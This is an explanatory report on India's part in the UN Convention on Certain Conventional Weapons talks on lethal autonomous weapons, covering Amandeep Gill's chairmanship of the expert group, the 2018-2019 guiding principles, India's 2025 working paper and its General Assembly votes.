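# India and the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons: chairing the experts, resisting a binding ban

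## What were the Geneva talks, and what would a ban mean?

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. An Indian ambassador, Amandeep Singh Gill, chaired the first formal expert group on the subject in 2017 and 2018, while India's own delegation declined to support a treaty banning the weapons.

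### In, on and out of the loop

The usual way of classifying these weapons comes from the US Department of Defense and is based on what a person still decides, not on how sophisticated the machine is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a weapon has a human "in the loop" if it attacks only targets that a person has selected. With a fire-and-forget missile, for example, a pilot picks a vehicle and launches the missile, which then steers itself to the target.

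When a human is "on the loop", the weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. Many warships carry close-in weapon systems, rapid-firing guns that can automatically detect and shoot at an incoming missile, because a crew would be too slow to aim.

A weapon with a human "out of the loop" needs no human action after it is activated. Some analysts put Israel's Harpy in this category. It is a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous, and Israel has reportedly exported it to countries including India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

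The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is blurry. A 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person supervising it, if the supervision was limited enough. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a history from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that the same report pointed to close-in guns as a sign of what was coming. The worry seems fair, because an operator with two seconds to override a gun has little real chance to stop it.

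States spent a decade arguing over the definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), much of it over single words. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft, characterised LAWS as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three verbs because looser wording might cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb could make the category too narrow. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, interpret these disputes as a proxy for a larger one about which weapons any future rules should cover.

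That reading is surely right, as the more extreme definitions show. China proposes to ban only "unacceptable" systems, meaning lethal autonomous ones that nobody can switch off, that kill indiscriminately and that keep learning by themselves. Few armies would want such systems, so the ban would restrict them little. A ban on everything that selects and engages targets by itself could cover guns that navies already have at sea. The expert group agreed on a characterisation by consensus only in September 2026, at the end of its latest mandate.

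### How the CCW makes rules, or fails to

The CCW is a framework treaty, with general provisions in its main text and rules on particular weapons in five protocols. The protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left over after a war. The parties can add a protocol for a new weapon without renegotiating the rest. As Blanchard and Goussac describe them, the protocols mainly prohibit or regulate the *use* of weapons. A LAWS protocol on the same pattern could forbid armies to use a weapon but still let them develop and store it.

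The treaty has 128 parties, including India, and they decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. Creutz (2026) observes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that this rule allows individual great powers to block decisions. States can also veto specific wording. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia's refusal was enough to remove the word "negotiate" at the Review Conference of November 2026.

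All CCW parties belong to the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, and other states, international organisations and campaigners may attend. Despite the name, its members are governments, which send diplomats, lawyers and military officers to speak for them. The chair drafts a report and the parties adopt it by consensus. The report can make recommendations but is not binding, and the group cannot decide to start negotiating a treaty. The CCW's parties make that decision at their annual meeting or at the Review Conference, which they normally hold every five years, and a single objection can block it there too. Any resulting protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it.

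Article 8 of the treaty provides one way round the consensus rule. A state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree (65 of the 128), a negotiating conference open to all states follows. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots drew attention to this route in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), and Panama's delegate suggested exploring it that September.

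### From informal meetings to an expert group

Autonomous weapons came to the UN's attention through its human rights work. In 2010 Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned the General Assembly about "lethal robotic technology". Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic called for a treaty in November 2012. The following year Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, urged states to adopt national moratoriums. Brazil and France then suggested that the CCW take up the matter, and in late 2013 its parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts.

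The experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016. These meetings could produce reports but had no mandate to work towards an agreed policy. Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, who chaired the 2016 meeting, recommended formal talks in a group open to all states, which would have to work on a definition. His report also recorded the view that letting a machine make life-and-death decisions is unacceptable, according to Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*.

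The CCW's Fifth Review Conference took up his recommendation in December 2016. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, Tehmina Janjua of Pakistan presided. The 89 participating states gave the new group ten days of meetings in 2017, with India as chair. They asked it to explore and agree on possible recommendations about options for dealing with LAWS, but did not ask it to negotiate.

Observers drew opposite conclusions from this. The British disarmament group Article 36 was hopeful in *States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (2016), noting that earlier CCW expert groups had led to new binding protocols. Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* added the precedent of blinding lasers, which the CCW's parties banned pre-emptively in 1995. The legal website Just Security, in *CCW Review Conference*, thought regulation remained unlikely because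 some governments wanted a ban while others were developing the weapons. Ten years on, there is an agreed set of elements but no protocol, which so far supports the sceptics.

### Four possible outcomes

Blanchard and Goussac interviewed officials from every UN regional group and found that governments hold more nuanced views than they express in public. States have argued over at least four outcomes, though to outsiders the debate sounds like a yes-or-no vote on a treaty.

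One proposal is a full ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic had called for. Pakistan was an early supporter. By February 2025 the Congressional Research Service counted it among some 30 states in favour of a pre-emptive ban, together with Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and many others in Latin America and Africa. It listed India among the opponents, alongside the United States, Russia, Israel, the United Kingdom, France and Germany.

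Several governments on that list of opponents want new rules. In 2022 France, Germany, Spain and four other European states proposed a two-tier approach. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that armies cannot use in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and regulate the rest. IHL requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. In 2023 fourteen states, most of them Latin American, submitted a complete draft protocol with binding prohibitions and regulations. The UN Secretary-General has also called for a two-tier treaty.

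The prohibition in the European version may add little by itself, since using a weapon that cannot comply with IHL is already unlawful. The gain would have to come from states agreeing which weapons cannot comply, and from the duties attached to all the others, such as testing, training, and limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate. States could also adopt the two-tier structure in a document without legal force, so a government can praise the approach without committing itself to new law.

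The number of governments ready to negotiate has grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 CCW parties that wanted to negotiate from the draft text, though their statement left open whether the result should be binding. France, Germany and Pakistan signed it. Varella (2026) reported in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that more than 70 states had taken the same position by March 2026. A state can oppose a full ban and still want to negotiate a new instrument of some kind, as France and Germany do.

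Under a political declaration, states would write down shared commitments, but a government that ignored them would not be breaking the law. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Türkiye favours a guideline of this sort to encourage the exchange of good practice. India supports what it calls a politically binding instrument, built on the Guiding Principles that the expert group agreed in 2018 and 2019. The United States launched its own declaration on military AI in 2023, outside the CCW, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024. The attraction of a political declaration is that the major military powers might sign it, but it is harder to say whether they would then behave differently.

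The remaining option is to rely on existing law, and its most important defenders are Russia and the United States. Both argue that international humanitarian law (IHL) already applies to every weapon, including these, and that autonomy may spare civilians. A 2018 US paper argued that automated target identification can let weapons strike more accurately and with less collateral damage. Russia repeated in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions. The United States is willing to keep working within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on how IHL applies to these weapons. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have taken a middle position, supporting prohibitions and regulations based on existing IHL.

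Critics of this view say that IHL has a gap. Its obligations fall on states and individuals, not machines, so it may be unclear who is accountable for an attack that no person specifically chose. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026, described this argument to Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Supporters of existing law answer that the commander who deploys the weapon remains accountable. Whether that is fair depends largely on how well the commander can foresee what the weapon will do.

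### What the campaigners ask for now

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, formed in October 2012 and now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of more than 300 organisations. It currently calls for a treaty that combines prohibitions with regulations. People often describe it as wanting to ban autonomous weapons, which is roughly accurate for its early years.

In its policy statement, Stop Killer Robots proposes a treaty covering every system that detects a target and applies force to it based on sensor readings, without an immediate human command. The treaty would prohibit two groups of these systems. The first group does not allow "meaningful human control", for instance because nobody can limit how long or where the systems operate, or because the type of target can change during a mission without a person's approval. The second group is all systems that target people, even under human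 control, because Stop Killer Robots argues that they reduce human beings to sensor data. Other systems would stay legal, but the rules would require users to understand both the weapon and the setting in which they use it.

As the examples above show, this is much narrower than a ban on all autonomous weapons. A navy could keep a gun that shoots down missiles if the crew understood it and controlled when and where it operated. A Harpy attacks radars, so it would be legal only if its users could limit when and where it operated. A sentry gun that fires at people its sensors detect would be illegal, even if a soldier supervised it closely.

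On this last point, the campaigners go further than most two-tier proposals. They would forbid a sentry gun even where it might pass the IHL test, such as on a fenced border strip with no civilians. The expert group's text does not address the point, and Stop Killer Robots wants negotiators to add it.

### A second forum in New York

By 2022 many governments were losing patience with the Geneva talks, and Austria led 70 states in a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in New York. In 2023 Austria put forward a resolution in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee. The full Assembly adopted it that December with 152 votes in favour. India was one of the few states that voted against it.

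Much of the Assembly's appeal is that it decides by majority, so opponents cannot block a resolution. In December 2025 it adopted its third resolution on LAWS by 164 votes to 6, over the objections of Russia and the United States. All 193 UN members have a seat in the Assembly, whereas the CCW has 128 parties and some small states have no mission in Geneva. The CCW deals with armed conflict, but delegates in New York can also raise police use of autonomous weapons or the risk of terrorists acquiring them. Ninety-six states attended two days of consultations there in May 2025.

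Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, but the Assembly can launch treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and the same could easily happen with autonomous weapons. A treaty negotiated through the Assembly might have stricter terms than anything the Geneva talks could produce, yet not apply to the armies most likely to use the weapons. States could also negotiate a ban outside the UN, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

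For now, most governments treat the New York talks as a supplement to the CCW. Bruun and colleagues found that most states at the 2025 consultations, including some impatient for a treaty, still considered the CCW the most suitable forum. In September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for the Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, South Africa demanded a clear negotiating mandate and, in the same statement, warned against moving the talks outside the CCW.

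## What did Amandeep Gill do as chair?

The Review Conference of December 2016 appointed Gill by name, according to the United Nations (2017). He was India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and had recently run the foreign ministry's disarmament division in New Delhi. In The Wire, Arun Mohan Sukumar of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, attributed the choice to India's predictable record on disarmament and the lack of opposition from the five permanent members of the Security Council. He also found little discussion of these weapons inside the Indian government. This probably helped, since neither camp had much reason to object to the chair's nationality.

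### What the chair could decide

Gill had a good deal of influence over what states discussed but very little over their conclusions. He drew up the programme of work, circulated questions in advance, invited outside experts and drafted the reports. But he could not change the group's mandate, and any one state could reject any sentence of a report. He also issued a chair's summary, a separate account of the discussion, under his own responsibility. States did not have to agree to it, so he could include proposals that would never have reached consensus. In *The changing role of multilateral forums in regulating armed conflict*, Gill (2021) called the summary a practical way to capture divergent views "without blocking progress on substance".

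India had its own delegation at the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists India as the ninth speaker in the opening debate and lists the chair separately, two days later. A chair works for all the parties, and other governments would have had little reason to trust Gill's drafts if he had also been arguing India's case. His texts as chair are therefore poor evidence of what India wanted.

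Gill seems to have spoken for India rather than as chair once. On the last day of the 2017 session, most states complained that his draft report lacked ambition and urgency. He replied that he shared their disappointment "from a national perspective", according to *Report on Activities*, Mary Wareham's (2018) record of the session for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The wording is a campaigner's paraphrase and doesn't specify what India would have preferred.

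### The first session, November 2017

The group lost half of its first year because some CCW members had not paid their share of the meeting costs. Brazil owed most of the arrears and had paid nothing since 2010. Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador presiding over the CCW that year, postponed the April session to August and then cancelled it. Brazil paid later in the year, in time for five days of talks in November, where it called for a ban for the first time.

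Delegates came from 86 countries. In September Gill had issued a three-page "food-for-thought" paper with broad questions about technology, military effects, and law and ethics, and he organised panels on the same subjects. The speakers included the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus and army officers from France, Britain and the United States. Sean Legassick of Google DeepMind said his company supported a ban. Two panellists argued that inspectors could verify a ban much as they verify the Chemical Weapons Convention, with help from industry.

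Ray Acheson followed the talks for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. Acheson praised the session on Gill's paper because delegations could respond to each other's proposals (Acheson 2017, *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*). Twelve states, including Austria, Brazil, Pakistan and Switzerland, wanted the group to move on from the panels to policy (Acheson 2017, *In pursuit of the unizonk*). Uganda's delegate thought the panels had already provided enough grounds for a ban and asked why governments were not listening to the panellists.

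Gill later said he had designed the 2017 discussions to raise awareness of the technology and separate it from the hype. He also said he had seen no exchange with industry in disarmament meetings between 2010 and 2017. This is a fair defence of one week of panels but a weaker reason for going slowly, because the CCW had already held three years of informal expert meetings.

States disagreed over the wording of Gill's draft report. China wanted to delete the paragraph stating that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and nine other states insisted on keeping it. Brazil disliked the phrase "human involvement". Gill answered that he had avoided all the competing terms so as not to prejudge the argument about human control.

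The group adopted the report on the Friday evening. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS finalises report*, its members agreed that international humanitarian law applies fully to lethal autonomous weapons, that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy, and that the talks should not hamper civilian research. They also agreed to continue the talks in 2018. The campaigners called 2017 a "lost year".

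### Definitions and human control in 2018

Gill stayed on as chair for 2018, when the group finally got ten days, five in April and five in August. Wareham's second *Report on Activities* (2018) records 84 countries attending in April, and UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* gives 88 for August. The agenda had four items: how to characterise the weapons, what part humans should play in using force, what military uses the weapons might have, and what to do about them.

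On the first item, Gill ran what he called a "LEGO exercise", in which delegations assembled attributes that a definition might eventually need. He avoided seeking a definition itself because he feared that an early one would miss weapons nobody had built yet. Delegations agreed that technical features alone would not be enough to characterise LAWS, because autonomy is a matter of degree and can vary between functions of the same weapon.

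The second item was harder because many states wanted to require "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred "human judgment". Gill put all the candidate phrases into one grid, which the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) reproduces. The grid has four verbs (such as "maintaining"), six qualifiers (such as "meaningful" and "sufficient") and eight nouns (such as "control" and "supervision"), which combine into 192 possible phrases.

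He then tried to get round the dispute with a diagram that delegates called the "sunrise slide". It divides the life of a weapon into stages at which people can exercise control:

- political direction before development
- research and development
- testing and certification
- deployment, training and command
- use, including the chance to abort
- assessment afterwards

Delegations could then discuss what people should do at each stage without first choosing a slogan. Gill believed this moved the talks forward, and it probably did make them more concrete. But it also made the main disagreement, about the moment of attack, easier to avoid.

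One of the four real weapons that delegations presented was an anti-tank artillery round that releases two smaller munitions, each of which scans an area 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. Each munition fires if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. A person chooses the area, but nobody can call the munitions back after release. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two countries. On the sunrise slide it has plenty of human control, all of it before release, but a rule that a person must approve each target would forbid it.

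### The fight of August 2018

The August session was supposed to recommend what the group should do next. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a new mandate "to negotiate a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. The proposal left open which weapons the instrument would prohibit. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, and the African Group also wanted to negotiate new law, according to *New law needed now* (Acheson, 2018).

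France and Germany preferred a political declaration. Germany also suggested modestly changing the group's mandate so that it would focus on agreeing options for an "outcome document".

Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States blocked all of these proposals. *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) reported that they called concrete action premature and wanted the group to explore the possible benefits of autonomous weapons. Britain took a milder position but would not accept a negotiating mandate either. Neither Acheson nor UNA-UK named India among the states that blocked the proposals.

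The states adopted the report at 1.15 on the Saturday morning. Their only recommendation was to meet for another ten days in 2019 under the same mandate, which the CCW's annual meeting in November cut to seven.

In its report, the group sorted the policy options into four categories: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, practical work on applying existing law, and no further legal measures. It said these were "not necessarily mutually exclusive". Gill included the full text of the Austrian, Brazilian and Chilean proposal in his summary, which kept it on the record even though the group had not adopted it. But the list of options did not show that most of the states wanted the first, because every state had to approve the text and the minority could block any description of the majority. Brazil had met the same difficulty when it asked for the 2017 report to mention the majority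 in favour of a binding instrument.

### Ten principles, then eleven

With the mandate blocked, the main result of Gill's two years was a list of ten "possible guiding principles". In 2019, under his successor as chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, the group added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, and inserted it as paragraph (c). The CCW's parties adopted all eleven that November and dropped the word "possible".

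The disarmament group Article 36 went through them one by one in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019).

| Paragraph | Content | Comment by Article 36 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS | Obvious, and leaves out human rights law |
| (b) | Humans stay responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine | Worth affirming |
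| (c), added in 2019 | Human-machine interaction should ensure lawful use; how much depends on the weapon and the setting | Useful, but a placeholder |
| (d) | States must ensure accountability, including through a human chain of command | Misses the commander who is accountable but not reasonably responsible |
| (e) | States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon | Repeats an existing treaty duty |
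| (f) | Developers should consider security, hacking, terrorists and proliferation | Could apply to any weapon |
| (g) | Risk assessment belongs in design, testing and deployment | Perhaps the only one that opens new ground |
| (h) | States should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with IHL | Treats new weapons as a protection for civilians |
| (i) | Policy should not treat the technology as if it were human | Probably a useful reminder |
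| (j) | Policy should not hamper peaceful uses | An exaggerated fear; the ban on blinding lasers did civilian technology no harm |
| (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework | "An" appropriate framework, not "the" |

The comment on paragraph (d) is the most serious, because a commander could formally satisfy the principle without being able to foresee whom the weapon will attack. None of the eleven paragraphs specifies how widely an army may let a weapon operate.

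Paragraph (c) comes closest, since it makes the operational setting relevant. But states chose the word "interaction", which is weaker than "control", in a year when the United States insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's report. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, record that states agreed interaction could take various forms at various stages, but did not agree on what type or degree of control each stage required.

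Gill concedes in his 2021 paper that principles might not be enough without a clear link to practice and accountability. He argues that agreement on a complex subject has to build up, and that starting with principles does not rule out a treaty later. He compares the LAWS talks with the UN talks on cyber conflict, where consensus collapsed in 2017, mainly over whether international law applied at all. States in the LAWS talks settled that question in the first week.

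Article 36 replies that the first principle rebutted a position no state had taken, since none had ever denied that IHL applied. That is true, but China had tried to delete the paragraph, so the wording had to be defended.

The principles were about as much as the five objecting states would accept in 2018, and on balance they were better than only agreeing to meet again. The risk that governments would treat them as the end of the work appeared almost at once, when France and Germany relabelled the eleven principles as a political declaration without changing their content.

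### How campaigners judged his chairmanship

The sharpest complaints concern the last two days of August 2018. On the Thursday, Gill introduced terms such as "human agency", "intelligent autonomous systems" and a "technology lighthouse mechanism". According to Acheson's *Effectuating our intention* (2018), no delegation understood the last term, and states spent scarce time working out what he meant. The objection is fair for the "lighthouse", which turned out to be a way of watching for new technology, but less fair for "intelligent autonomous systems", which already appears in Digital Watch's summary of the 2017 conclusions.

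Acheson also reported that few delegates had expected to negotiate principles, and that they realised only on the Friday that they would have to agree to the text. Late-night drafting favours large delegations and whoever writes the text. Venezuela had, however, already submitted a paper of general principles for the Non-Aligned Movement in April.

Some of the criticism was about what the drafts said. Gill's August draft suggested that autonomous weapons might help armies comply with the law, which the United States and Australia liked and several Latin American governments refused to accept. The compromise was the final principle (h) in the table above, which does not use the word "benefits". Two drafts of the 2017 report also said that civilian industry, not the military, was driving the technology. States got that claim removed, and Acheson (2017), in *These are the droids we're looking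 for*, saw the claim as an attempt to hide the arms industry's role.

Still, the campaigners mostly did not blame Gill for the lack of a treaty. In November 2018 Wareham told the CCW's parties that her coalition was "grateful to the chair for his work to achieve this substantive outcome", according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on the Way Forward* (2018). Speakers at the UN routinely thank chairs, but she chose to call the outcome substantive. She then complained that it was a report and not a binding instrument. In the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities 2018* (2021), she blamed the poor result on the consensus rule and the small group of states that abused it.

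A different chair might have circulated the principles earlier and in plainer words, but it seems no chair could have persuaded the United States and Russia to accept a negotiating mandate, which both had said beforehand they would reject.

### Gill's own views

On the first day of the 2017 session, Gill published *The AI battlefield* (2017) in The Hindu under his own name. He argued that the world needed norms on autonomy in war and that only intergovernmental forums could extend them everywhere, because governments still decide matters of war and peace. He neither endorsed nor rejected a ban. His main proposal was "distributed technology governance", in which international law, national regulation and industry's own rules would each cover part of the problem and develop together.

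After leaving the chair, Gill gave more detail in the 2021 paper. He proposed to treat the eleven principles as core norms and to add three things. States would reach practical understandings on how to review new weapons and rule out those that cannot comply with IHL. They would reach similar understandings on the quality of human control over military AI, including software that only advises commanders. The CCW would regularly discuss new technology, with engineers and companies taking part. Each government would implement the scheme itself, and governments would put pressure on one another by sharing their experience in Geneva.

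In the paper, Gill thinks that diplomats value treaties too much in this field, though he does not oppose them and would keep intrusive inspections where the stakes are very high. Nuclear inspectors can watch enrichment plants, but software is easy to copy and adapt, and he could see no practical way to keep the ingredients of autonomous weapons out of military hands. Two panellists at the 2017 session he chaired, however, had said that a ban was verifiable.

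His alternative also has a verification problem. Peer pressure works only if governments can see what their peers are doing, and delegations noted in 2018 that few weapon reviews are public. A government could approve a doubtful weapon in private and still report good practice in Geneva.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Gill as his envoy on technology in 2022, and in 2025 the envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres has been much firmer about lethal autonomous weapons than Gill was in print. In November 2018 he urged states to ban them as "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", and in 2023 he asked for a two-tier treaty by 2026, whereas India prefers a political declaration.

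Gill has worked for a government that declines to support a treaty and for a Secretary-General who wants one. Neither position is necessarily his own. An ambassador represents his government whatever he thinks privately, and the UN Charter forbids UN officials to take instructions from any government. The 2021 paper is a better guide to his views, because he wrote it while running a digital health research project in Geneva.

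## What has India proposed and voted for?

India's aims in 2017 and 2018 are hard to establish. A search found no text of its speech in the opening debate of November 2017. Campaigners' lists of the states that blocked a negotiating mandate in August 2018 do not include India, but this is weak evidence of its aims, because a government that expects others to object has no need to object itself.

The CCW's Review Conference of December 2021 ended without progress towards binding rules. The Japan Times (2021) attributed this to Japan, the United States and "other countries", so India's role there is also unclear. India first declared its support for a political instrument some time before March 2024, when its ambassador said that it had "already stated" this support.

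### A treaty in principle, but not yet

In November 2023 the CCW's parties asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and gave it up to 20 days of meetings across 2024 and 2025 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The instrument could be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about its legal form could still work on its content.

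When that work began, Ambassador Anupam Ray told the group on 4 March that India favours legally binding instruments in arms control "as a matter of principle" (Ray, 2024, *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*). He added that "much more work is required" before states could usefully negotiate one on these weapons. In the meantime, he said, India could support a politically binding instrument based on the Guiding Principles.

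Ray also warned against "parallel sets of rules", ten weeks after the General Assembly passed its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. He wanted the talks to stay in the CCW and to take account of the wars then under way, in which armies were using weapons with autonomous features on a scale he called unprecedented.

India opposed starting treaty negotiations at that point, but it did not reject rules or rule out a later treaty. Ray did not define how much work would be enough, but he gave a hint on 26 August 2024, when he told the group that consensus on characterisation and definitions "must be the priority". In the same speech he repeated the offer of a political instrument but left out the sentence about favouring binding ones. The speech was short, so the omission may mean nothing.

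India's record on landmines gives some idea of how it applies the principle. India supports a world free of anti-personnel mines but has not joined the 1997 treaty that bans them, and it abstained on General Assembly resolutions about that treaty in 2023 and 2025. It did join the CCW protocol that regulates mines, and India (2025) told the First Committee when explaining its votes that it had stopped producing undetectable mines under that protocol. The protocol is legally binding, so India does accept binding rules on weapons, at least where they let it keep the weapon.

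### The working paper of May 2025

India went further in its three-page working paper *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). It supports prohibiting the use of fully autonomous LAWS that armies cannot use in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL). For all other LAWS, it asks the expert group to identify suitable regulations on use. France, Germany and other European states proposed the same two-tier structure in 2022.

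The prohibition would cover only use, so states could still develop, build, store and sell weapons whose use is prohibited. India wants any regulations to avoid restricting the underlying technology, and each state would implement them through its own national policies. The technical safeguards would be voluntary and include fail-safe mechanisms, automatic deactivation, testing and certification, training for operators and commanders, and the exchange of good practice between states.

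India also leaves the legal form open. It uses the term "framework" throughout its paper and defines it loosely enough to cover anything from a set of norms to a list of "possible measures". A government could therefore accept the whole paper and still refuse a treaty.

India believes the human operator or user always bears ultimate responsibility. It asks the group not to prejudge the separate question of when a state is responsible for wrongful acts, which other UN bodies are discussing. But it wants to hold governments accountable if they help terrorists who misuse these weapons.

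In much of the paper, India seeks to narrow the range of weapons the framework would cover. It considers a weapon fully autonomous only if humans are out of the loop for all three steps of identifying, selecting and engaging the target, and lethal only if both its design and its use make it so. India wants the framework to regulate only LAWS "designed for use against humans", because it thinks the legal and ethical problems come mainly from letting machines decide who lives and dies. The framework should exclude weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop, as well as uncrewed vehicles, a term India does not explain.

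### Three weapons under India's tests

India gives no examples in its paper. The application below is this author's and not India's, and Indian officials might dispute parts of it.

The first example is an armed drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself while an operator watches a screen and can call off the attack. Because a human is on the loop, the drone is not fully autonomous and India's prohibition does not cover it. If an army already uses the drone, the framework excludes it altogether. The status of a new model is less certain, because India exempts supervised weapons "already in use" and does not mention future ones. But a new model would probably be excluded too, because the framework also excludes uncrewed vehicles. India does not specify how much time the operator must have to intervene, so two seconds would apparently be enough.

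The second weapon is an unsupervised munition that attacks radars, like the Harpy that Israel has reportedly sold to India. It is fully autonomous by India's definition, since no human takes part in identifying, selecting or engaging the target. But India's framework covers only weapons that are designed to kill and also have a lethal effect. This munition was designed to destroy radars, so it falls outside the framework even if the explosion kills the radar's crew. IHL would still apply to the attack, as India accepts it does to every weapon, but no new prohibition or regulation would.

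The third weapon is an unsupervised system that searches for people and shoots them. It is fully autonomous and designed for use against humans, so it is the kind of weapon India wants to regulate. Whether India would prohibit its use depends on whether the system could comply with IHL. It would have to tell soldiers from civilians and recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, whom the law protects. If it could not do this in any setting, its use would be forbidden.

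The word "cannot" leaves room for argument, though. An army might claim that the system could operate lawfully on a fenced strip of border with no civilians in it. The system would then count as a weapon that can comply, which India would regulate instead of prohibiting. The army's own government would presumably make that judgment, since India wants national implementation and proposes no outside body to check it. The exclusion of uncrewed vehicles is another possible loophole, because the owner of a system that drives or flies could argue that it is an uncrewed vehicle. India surely did not intend to exempt every robot that moves, and may have meant to exclude only the vehicle and not the weapon on it, but the sentence as written doesn't make that distinction.

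### What counts as human control

By September 2025 the chair's draft contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which joined the two rival terms of 2018. In a statement on 2 September, India (2025) expressed concern that states would read different duties into the combined phrase. It pointed out that the group had agreed on "human judgement" in its 2019 report and on "control" in its 2023 report, but had never joined the two.

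India then said the phrase "does not imply continuous human involvement during system operation" and that decisions made beforehand, during design, programming and mission planning, should be able to satisfy it. It based this reading on Guiding Principle (c), under which the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the setting.

On this reading, the people-hunting system above could be under human control even with nobody watching it, because its planners would have chosen the area, duration and target description before launch. The anti-tank round that delegates studied in 2018, whose munitions nobody can call back, would qualify even more easily.

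Limits on where and for how long a weapon operates are a real form of control, and campaigners want them too, but India did not propose any. It asked which factors should define the "context", listing the complexity of the environment, the type of mission, the characteristics of the target and the capabilities of the weapon, and wanted the group to discuss them further. Without an answer, sending a weapon into a city for a week counts as a prior decision just as much as sending it over open sea for ten minutes.

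India said it was "not entirely opposed" to the phrase and would keep examining it. It also suggested moving it to the draft's section on obligations. Other governments wanted to move faster, and three days later Brazil's group of 42 said it was ready to negotiate from the draft.

### The votes in New York

India's votes at the General Assembly have moved further than its speeches in Geneva.

| Vote | In favour | What the resolution did | India's vote |
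|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | Sought a report from the Secretary-General | Against |
| General Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | Created a forum for talks in New York | Abstained |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | Urged the CCW to complete its elements "with a view to future negotiation" | In favour, abstaining on one paragraph |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | Called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | Not established, but not against |

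Russia, which also voted no in 2023, argued that the resolution would undermine the expert group by moving the subject to New York. The United States told the First Committee that it too opposed a parallel process and that the time was not right to negotiate a treaty, but it still supported the resolution, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). India's delegate spoke at the same meeting before the vote to explain India's abstentions on landmines and the arms trade, but he did not mention autonomous weapons.

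A year later India abstained. The voting record in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows that only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, while fifteen states abstained, including China, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. Pakistan voted in favour. It is hard to argue that India softened its vote because it liked this text better, since the resolution created what Human Rights Watch (2024) called a new forum under UN auspices, and Ray had warned against parallel tracks that March.

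India's vote in favour in November 2025 is easier to explain, because that resolution sent the work back to the forum India prefers, the CCW. As Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported, its main request was for the CCW's parties to finish the elements that their expert group was drafting. The committee adopted the resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. In its explanation of vote, a short statement for the record, India thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns and repeated that the CCW was the appropriate forum.

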